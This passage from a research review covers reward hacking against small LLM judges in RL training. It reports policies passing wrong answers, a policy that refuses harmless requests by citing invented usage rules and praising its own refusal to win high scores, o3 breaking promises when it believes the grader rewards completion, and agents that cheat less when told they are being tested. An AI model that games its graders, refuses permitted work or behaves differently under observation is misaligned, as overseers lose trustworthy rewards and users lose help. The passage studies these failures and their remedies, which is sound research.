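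The table lists the pairings by the judge's AUC on the policy's answers before training. Depth is the average over steps 101 to 150, and the last column gives the typical step at which h reached 0.3.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → late | Depth | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 45 |
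| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 19 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 18 |
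| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 17 |

None of these judges clearly improved accuracy on held-out problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this was due to the judges, because the same training with true labels raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with true labels either.

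Exploitation tended to be shallower when the judge's AUC was higher. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But 12 pairings are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor. AUC and the gap are also closely related, because Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, and there were only two policies.

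Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance are more informative. The first compares the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, paired with the smaller policy, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, paired with the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy, so the gap account predicts that its exploitation would come no sooner and go no deeper. But h reached 0.3 at step 17 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and at step 45 with the 7-billion-parameter judge, and the depths were 0.82 and 0.41. The second comparison pairs the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter one with the larger policy. It went against the gap account in the same way, with depths of 0.98 and 0.65.

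A judge's size was a poor substitute for accuracy. Within each model family, the larger judge resisted exploitation better, but against the same policy, the judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

The policies got wrong answers accepted by writing fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, rather than gibberish or fake messages. In one solution, the policy added up the 5, 8 and 28 pictures drawn by three people and got 31 instead of 41. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127), followed by a slip in arithmetic (54).

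This may explain why AUC helped predict exploitation here, although a judge's ordinary accuracy didn't in Lyu and colleagues' study. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers, and the policy went on to exploit the kinds of mistake those answers already contained. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited worthless answers of a kind that a normal accuracy test rarely includes. An accurate judge therefore offers some protection against plausible mistakes, but not necessarily against strange inputs.

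Wang's results provide little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Exploitation was about as deep there as with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but both were so close to the maximum that any difference would have been hard to detect. The smaller judge also came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy, so it was not clearly less capable.

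### A stronger policy with the same judge

Four of Wang's judges trained both policies, which allows a more direct test of the gap account. For three of them, tripling the policy's size barely changed the depth of exploitation. With the fourth, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, exploitation was shallower for the larger policy (0.65) than for the smaller one (0.82). Gao and colleagues also found that policy size mattered little.

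All four judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller policy's, presumably because the larger policy's mistakes were subtler. The two accounts therefore overlap, because a stronger policy can make its judge less accurate before it has learned any exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested a wider range of sizes on creative writing. It used Qwen3 models throughout, with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. It trained the policies with online DPO rather than GRPO. In online DPO, the policy writes two stories for each prompt and learns from the judge's choice between them. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, compared the trained policies and gave them Elo ratings.

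The table shows the average rating of each policy's five best checkpoints, for judges that answer without reasoning first.

| Policy | Judge | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 |

Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But the highest-rated policy was twice as large as its judge. Across all pairings with this kind of judge, doubling the policy's size added about 176 points to its rating, and doubling the judge's size added about 136. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 136 points means winning roughly 69% of comparisons. So at these sizes, the policy's greater ability outweighed any extra exploitation.

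The results were less reassuring for a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. In runs of about 460 steps, the two smallest policies reached their best rating near the end, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest peak, but it came at around step 130, and the policy's rating declined for most of the run. This is the clearest sign that a stronger policy may exploit a judge sooner. Raychev and colleagues suggest that explanation but do not claim to have shown it, and the results are not averages over repeated runs.

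They also found that a more accurate judge isn't always a better source of rewards. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy on a fixed set of story pairs rose from 79.2% at step 250 of its training to 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained the better policy. If the judge account is right, the judge probably needs to be accurate on the policy's own changing responses, which a fixed benchmark doesn't measure.

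All these ratings depend on a reference judge from the same model family, which may have its own weaknesses. In the pairing of a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge without reasoning, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. A large reference judge can also be exploited. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' chat experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy misled a 120-billion-parameter judge.

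### Policies that aim at the grader

In most experiments on judge exploitation, the policy finds an exploit by chance and training reinforces it. A more capable policy might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, so it could find exploits it would almost never produce by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this tendency reward-seeking. It measures the tendency at several points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

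They fine-tuned two copies of the model from each point on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

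| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. It also sided increasingly with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, while its response to other authorities changed much less. In a separate test on coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the cheating version by 86.

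These results make it plausible that long reinforcement learning produces policies that focus more on their judge. They don't show that greater capability is the cause, since training changes much else about a model. The researchers also didn't measure whether reward-seeking policies exploit a small judge more than other policies do.

Among finished models, some of the most capable cheat the least. The safety company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents fool a scoring system or cross a boundary instead of doing a task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. These large differences suggest that a developer's training methods matter a lot, and that cheating doesn't have to rise with capability.

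A low rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it. All these tests involved finished agents rather than policies training against a judge, so they bear only indirectly on small safety judges.

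### Without an answer key

In mathematics, a developer can use an answer key to see when the reward stops tracking true quality. Safety training has no such key, so the developer has to rely on people or on a reference judge, and the result can depend on which reference judge they pick, as it did in Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs. A safety policy could therefore get worse after its peak, as Kenton and colleagues' policy did, without the developer noticing.

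The capability gap may also matter less for some safety judgments than it does in mathematics. A judge checking a final answer without a reference more or less has to solve the problem, but it can recognise instructions for a weapon without being able to write them. A small judge might therefore still catch obvious harm from a much stronger policy. It would have more trouble where the harm depends on expert knowledge, such as whether a recommended drug combination is dangerous or a piece of code is malicious. Testing this would require training policies of very different ability against the same small safety judge.

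The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' Qwen2.5 defenders. By GPT-4o's scoring, the 14-billion-parameter defender improved proportionally more than the 7-billion-parameter one with either guard model as the reward. This is contrary to what we would expect if exploitation got worse as the policy became more capable than its judge. But the larger defender was only twice the size and was safer to begin with, so the comparison can't rule out worse exploitation at wider capability gaps.

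The explanation based on the judge is easier to apply to safety. Guard models of similar size differ widely in accuracy, as Wang's judges did. A developer therefore has more reason to compare guard models' accuracy on the policy's own responses than to pick the largest model. Without an answer key, that comparison requires human labels.

Debate might be harder to transfer to safety training. Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and they warn that a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Their reward scheme could also encourage over-refusal, because a critic that receives 1 − r gains whenever the judge fails a response, even a harmless one. The critic learned to quibble over the wording of mathematics problems, and in safety training it could learn to point out a conceivable misuse of almost any helpful answer.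 A word limit would not prevent that.

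## Does a small judge resist better if it reasons first?

Policies seem to exploit a small judge more slowly when it reasons before its verdict, but they still exploit it. In the most detailed comparison, policies trained against reasoning judges also won high scores from a much larger reference judge, and at least one did so by refusing harmless requests. On safety questions, small judges gain little accuracy from reasoning, and clear written criteria may help them more.

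### The same judges with and without reasoning

In their general chat experiments, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI. The large model scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores. Some of the small judges learned to output only the score. Others also learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning, a method called distillation. The researchers then trained these reasoning judges with GRPO, which mainly taught them to follow the output format and reduced malformed outputs from 5% to 10% of the total to less than 1%.

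Each judge then supplied the reward in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The policies were the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The large model, as the reference judge, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Judges that did not reason first led to severe overoptimization at every size. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with that judge didn't help at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

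When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did less well. Its policies reached a higher peak than those trained with a judge that didn't reason, but they still got worse afterwards.

A test on fixed responses would not have predicted this difference. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the large reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9, even though the reference judge's ratings fell for policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

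### High scores for needless refusals

The late jump in scores came from a strategy of refusing harmless requests, not from better answers. The researchers found this when they read the output of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, for example, the policy refused and cited a made-up usage rule that forbade the task. It then added text that made the response appear to have ended, followed by praise for its own refusal. The policy used this strategy consistently across the about 100 examples they inspected.

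The reference judge accepted the invented rules and gave such refusals high scores. Its prompt already included a warning about responses crafted to win a high score, and rewriting the prompt to target this pattern did not help.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well, so the exploit may depend on what the starting policy tends to write.

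The Llama policy exploited a weakness that its training judge and the reference judge shared, so the rise in the reference judge's scores is weak evidence that reasoning made the small judges robust. Distillation may partly explain the shared weakness, because a small judge trained to copy a large judge's reasoning could also copy its mistakes.

Another experiment fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the large model's reasoning. Agreement was only slightly lower, at 85.1 and 86.0, but the reference judge's scores fell during policy training, much as they had with non-reasoning judges. They conclude that access to the large model's reasoning is essential for a good reasoning judge. Another possibility is that policies exploited both kinds of judge, and the reference judge detected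 this only when the small judge's weaknesses differed from its own. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges.

### What this means for safety rewards

In general chat, refusing a harmless request should score low, so the policy had to add an elaborate justification to score high. If a safety reward gives every refusal full marks, the policy can score high by refusing without any justification.

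The risk is different when the reward depends on whether a refusal was justified. The policy gains nothing by inventing a rule if the developer has labelled each training prompt as harmful or harmless in advance, as Lee and colleagues did. But if the judge has to decide, an invented rule could lead it to classify a harmless request as forbidden. Qwen's hybrid reward caps the score of every refusal, whether or not it was justified, which works as long as the guard model still classifies the response as a refusal.

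The exploit could also distort an evaluation, because a reference judge that accepts the excuse would count over-refusal as good behaviour. Counting refusals on prompts already known to be harmless, as XSTest does, would reveal the problem without anyone judging the excuse. Liu and colleagues did not train with a safety reward, so it isn't known how readily a policy trained with one would learn the same exploit.

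### How much reasoning, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning that the large model had written at low, medium and high effort. Longer reasoning made the judges agree better with the large model. The last column shows tokens per verdict multiplied by 76,800, the number of rollouts in a run like Lee and colleagues'.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per verdict | Agreement | Tokens per run |
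|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 3.3 million |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 15 million |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 75 million |

Policies exploited the low-effort judge fastest and most severely. Training against the medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained against the high-effort judge. The reference judge made all these comparisons, so some of the apparent gain from longer reasoning may again come from policies deceiving that judge.

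In this setting, policies still exploited the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning when the large model wrote a rubric for each prompt, even though the judge's agreement reached 89.7, slightly above that of the best reasoning judge. Reasoning without fine-tuning was not enough either. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B reasoning judge soon earned higher rewards from it, but their scores from the reference judge improved little.

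Running the reasoning judges doubled the number of GPUs needed, adding about 3,840 GPU-hours. Comparing responses in pairs takes even more compute, because eight responses make 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. Pairwise judging was no safer, since a Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts partly by adding made-up requirements to the user's request and then meeting them.

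### Reasoning and accuracy on safety

General chat may not be a good guide to safety, where a judge often has to apply fixed criteria. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench's pairs of responses, with reasoning on and off. They also tested the non-reasoning judges with a written rubric. The table shows percentage accuracy; guessing would score 50.

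| Judge | Safety, no reasoning | Safety, reasoning | Safety, rubric only | Hard chat, no reasoning | Hard chat, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| 1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
| 4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 60.1 | 78.8 |

Reasoning first raised the largest judge's score by 19 points on hard chat but by only 3.5 on safety, where the rubric added 11. The smallest judge was slightly worse than chance on safety with or without reasoning. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 58%, which is still too low to use as a reward.

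The rubric's advantage may be overstated. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each RewardBench subset. Some of the safety subsets contain only prompts that a model should refuse, and others only prompts it should answer, so a rubric written for one of them could reveal much of the answer. A developer who has already sorted the training prompts could legitimately do the same, but one who hasn't should expect a smaller gain.

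Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less easily swayed by irrelevant features. When the two responses in a safety pair swapped places, the judge kept its verdict in 93.4% of cases with reasoning and 88.9% without. When the worse response was padded to test for length bias, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without, though none of these pairs concerned safety.

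Reasoning may not improve guard models. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had the model write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model began to write.

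Reasoning can even hurt when false alarms have to be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data that Na later used. Reasoning raised this model's overall accuracy, which it did not do for Na's smaller model. But when the researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

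The loss came from overconfidence. Reasoning pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate mistakes from correct verdicts. In one example, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

This matters for a reward based on the judge's probability, because extreme probabilities make the reward behave much like a 0/1 verdict. In Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, the 0/1 version of Jev's reward left more harmful responses that were confidently passed than the probability version did. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from the two modes kept most of the benefits of each, though they did not train a policy with the combined score.

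The evidence on large judges is no clearer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that, by the end of a coding run, reasoning had made one large judge more accurate and another less accurate.

Estimates of how much extra computation reasoning needs differ widely. Na estimates that using a small classifier without reasoning reduces computation about 100-fold, but the formula treats every written token as a new pass over the whole input. Software normally stores its earlier calculations, so each new token needs far less computation than that. Jayarao and colleagues calculated that reasoning needed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation on safety pairs. Reasoning can increase the delay by more than this, because a model reads its input all at once but writes one token at a time.

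### Training a small safety judge to reason

The closest example of a small reasoning judge in safety training comes from researchers at Meta. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason briefly and then label a text safe or unsafe. They also trained the judge to pick the better of two continuations of a text. The reward was 1 for a correct final verdict and 0 otherwise, so the training didn't need examples of good reasoning.

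The judge's safety score started close to chance and levelled off at an average reward of 0.94 after about 100 steps, while its quality score kept improving until training ended at step 500. The safety examples were probably easy, because Tan and colleagues kept only texts that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled the same way all eight times. The 0.94 is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge handles borderline cases.

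They then used this judge to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue unsafe web text in a safe direction. For each passage, the model wrote 16 continuations, and the judge gave each one five safety verdicts and five rounds of quality comparisons. The model learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations through online DPO. After 2,000 steps, its average score on safety tests had risen from 76.9 to 91.1, and its continuations of unsafe passages beat those of the original model 77.7% of the time. gpt-oss-120b judged both results.

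This experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge can make a smaller policy safer without ruining its writing. It had no matching run with a non-reasoning judge, so it's unclear whether reasoning was responsible. The 128-token continuations also left the policy little room for the long excuses that Llama learned in the chat experiments.

### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that read a developer's content rules along with the text to be judged. They are too large to count as small judges, but they might solve the problem Alloula and colleagues found, that judges largely ignored changes to their rules. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts under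 given rules. In some product launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation.

The special training helped the models follow several sets of rules at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter model gave the correct label under every set of rules for 43.6% of test items, up from 32.1% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. The 120-billion-parameter version did only slightly better, at 46.3%.

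On ToxicChat, the 20-billion-parameter model's F1 was 79.9. Qwen3Guard-4B, which is a fifth of the size and doesn't reason, reached 80.9 in the better of its two modes when Qwen tested it. The two tests used different content rules, but the results don't suggest that reasoning is worth the extra compute on familiar kinds of harm. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

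Reading the rules may help more with less familiar kinds of harm. *SafePro* (2026) tested models on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The 20-billion-parameter model detected 50.5% of them, and Qwen3Guard-8B detected 10.9%. But the larger model was given content rules written to match the benchmark, while Qwen3Guard had only its built-in categories, so the gap reflects the rules and the difference in size as well as any benefit from reasoning.

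*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models handle long rule sets. A model had to name every rule that a conversation broke, from a set of either about 16 independent rules or about 29 rules that included exceptions and conditions. The table shows the percentage of lists that were entirely correct. Two 8-billion-parameter guard models that accept custom rules could check only one rule at a time.

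| Model | Independent rules, together | With exceptions, together | Independent rules, one by one | With exceptions, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 37.5 | 28.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| FlexGuard 8B | – | – | 26.7 | 6.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B | – | – | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.5 |

Both gpt-oss-safeguard models almost always failed when they had to work out from the full set which exceptions applied. They did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied its relevant exceptions. That approach requires a separate verdict on every rule for each rollout, as Liao and colleagues' rules do. A reward usually needs only one verdict on the whole response, which is easier than listing every broken rule, so these scores understate how useful the models could be as judges.

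The benchmark also suggests that extra reasoning helps more with some kinds of rules than others. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum changed little on independent rules. On a looser measure that gives credit for nearly complete lists, it added 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and 14.5 on rules written in an invented vocabulary.

Nobody in these tests trained a policy against gpt-oss-safeguard, but one of OpenAI's results suggests a weakness that a policy might find. In a chat test where user messages pushed the model to break a system instruction, the 20-billion-parameter version resisted 51.2% of attempts, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary gpt-oss model. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the rules they were given. A policy that makes up its own rules could exploit both weaknesses.

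## Which changes to training reduce exploitation?

Reasoning slows the exploitation of a small judge but doesn't stop it, so researchers have also tried changing the training. Several of these changes work well, though nearly all the tests come from mathematics, code and question answering. Of the experiments below, only those that retrain a judge on its own mistakes used safety data. Among the remedies already described, researchers have tested helpfulness terms and delegation to a stronger judge on safety, but debate with a trained critic only on mathematics.

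### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Many exploits depend on a detail of the response. In one run with a small mathematics judge, the policy earned high scores for wrong answers by filling them with brackets and new HTML tags. Without the brackets, the same answers would presumably have scored much lower. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats such an exploit as a sharp peak in the reward. Its method trains the policy to prefer flat regions, where similar responses earn similar scores.

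Their reason is that a sharp peak is evidence of a wrong score. Two responses that say nearly the same thing should be nearly equally good, so if the judge scores them far apart, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Suppose the true scores of two similar responses can differ by at most D, but the judge's scores differ by more than K, which is larger than D. If a share P of the policy's response pairs are like this, the judge's average error on pairs exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

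2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ is the logistic function and the error is the loss normally used to train reward models. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. Fewer sharp pairs mean a smaller guaranteed error.

To find flat regions, gradient regularization has the policy maximize

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change to the weights would change the reward a lot. The software estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again on the same responses. This is cheap. In one experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds on average, and regularization lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

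Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In other runs, a program checked the answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy answered correctly.

| Training | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
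|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No protection | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without protection, the larger policy exploited the judge so much that it could solve almost no problems by the end. Gradient regularization prevented this, although both policies still did worse than with the program. Regularization also added 3 to 4 points in the runs with the program, so a little of its benefit is unrelated to judges. Only the smaller policy's figures are averages over several runs.

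In general chat, where trained reward models supplied the reward, the method beat a KL penalty at all three policy sizes. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the method and 52.8% when trained with the KL penalty. But GPT-4.1-nano both generated the preference data and judged the final comparisons, so its biases could have helped every trained policy without the evaluation revealing it.

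The theory assumes that quality changes gradually between similar responses, which is doubtful for safety, where one wrong number in a dosage can make an answer dangerous. It also does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A reward that gives every refusal a score of 1 creates such a region, because a policy that refuses everything earns 1 however it words its refusals. Gradient regularization gives the policy no reason to leave this region and might even draw it in. Ackermann and colleagues warn about flat but incorrect regions in general, but they did not encounter one or train with a safety reward.

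### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty makes a response costly if the starting policy was unlikely to write it. In theory, the policy that best balances a reward r against a penalty of weight β writes response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing it. If an exploit earns 1 point more than an ordinary answer and β is 0.1, training can multiply the odds of the exploit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An exploit that the starting policy writes once in a million responses then rises to only about 2% of them. One that it writes once in a hundred ends up in nearly all of them. Real runs usually stop before they reach this balance, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale of the reward. Still, the penalty should work better against strange exploits than against existing habits.

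This may explain why studies disagree about KL penalties. The brackets and tags in Ackermann and colleagues' runs were presumably rare at the start of training, and the penalty raised the larger policy's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, though it made little difference to the smaller policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues found no benefit at any weight in their chat experiments, possibly because their policies only had to exaggerate things they already did.

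Ackermann and colleagues made the KL penalty more effective by regularly replacing the reference copy with the current policy. In a test on summarizing online posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% with a fixed reference copy. In theory, keeping the copy fixed and dividing the penalty weight β by the number of phases should produce the same policy. Lowering β did not work as well in practice. Ackermann and colleagues think replacing the copy works better because each phase between replacements lasts long enough for the policy to settle in a flat region.

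### Penalties that move the problem

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. A small open judge checked each sentence against the passages, and the reward was the share of sentences it marked as supported. The policy could exploit this reward by copying from the passages, because a copied sentence almost always passes. Before training, it already copied 38.8% of its words.

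| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence is one that the judge accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Plain GRPO produced short, copied answers. The KL penalty kept copying at its starting level, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty on copying, the policy stopped copying but declined most of the questions. The reward rose in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward and the copying rate would have mistaken the copying penalty for a success.

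Most chat models refuse some requests before training begins, so in safety training too, a policy can avoid a penalty by refusing. If a developer penalises disclaimers, for example, the policy might drop the disclaimer and answer safely, or it might refuse more often. Pham and colleagues' results suggest measuring how often each happens before trusting such a penalty.

Their own remedy gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied, adds information beyond the question and is supported by the passages. Each sentence's advantage is then calculated from the credits of all the sentences in the group's eight answers. A sentence without credit therefore always ranks last, whereas GRPO would reward a copied sentence for appearing in a high-scoring answer. Across 20 combinations of policy and dataset, the typical policy made 38% fewer errors in the sentences it wrote itself and produced 46% more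 supported ones, according to judges not used in training. No policy copied more, wrote less or refused more by more than a small margin. Qwen's hybrid reward applies a similar principle to safety by giving the highest reward to answers that are both safe and useful.

### Retraining the judge on its own mistakes

Developers can also repair the judge before training. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses a reward model to find its own errors. The method starts with two policies, one trained on human preferences and one trained on the same preferences reversed. The first policy writes good responses. At each token, the software considers the most likely options and picks the one that lowers the reward model's score the most. This can produce a good response with a bad score, which is equivalent to a false alarm. The second policy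 writes bad responses, and the software picks tokens that raise the score, which can produce a false pass.

Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They kept a new response only if the reward model misranked it against its counterpart, then added it to the data with the correct label and retrained the model from scratch. The training sets grew by about 10%.

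The REFORM experiments used two collections of safety preferences, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and BeaverTails, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral as both reward model and policy. On average, the retrained models were less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

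Policies trained with the repaired reward models got about the same harmlessness scores from Gemini as before, or slightly better ones, and their answers remained fluent. This is encouraging but not a strong test of exploitation, because the PPO runs used early stopping, which prevents much of the damage by itself, and the reward models were already not very accurate before the repair.

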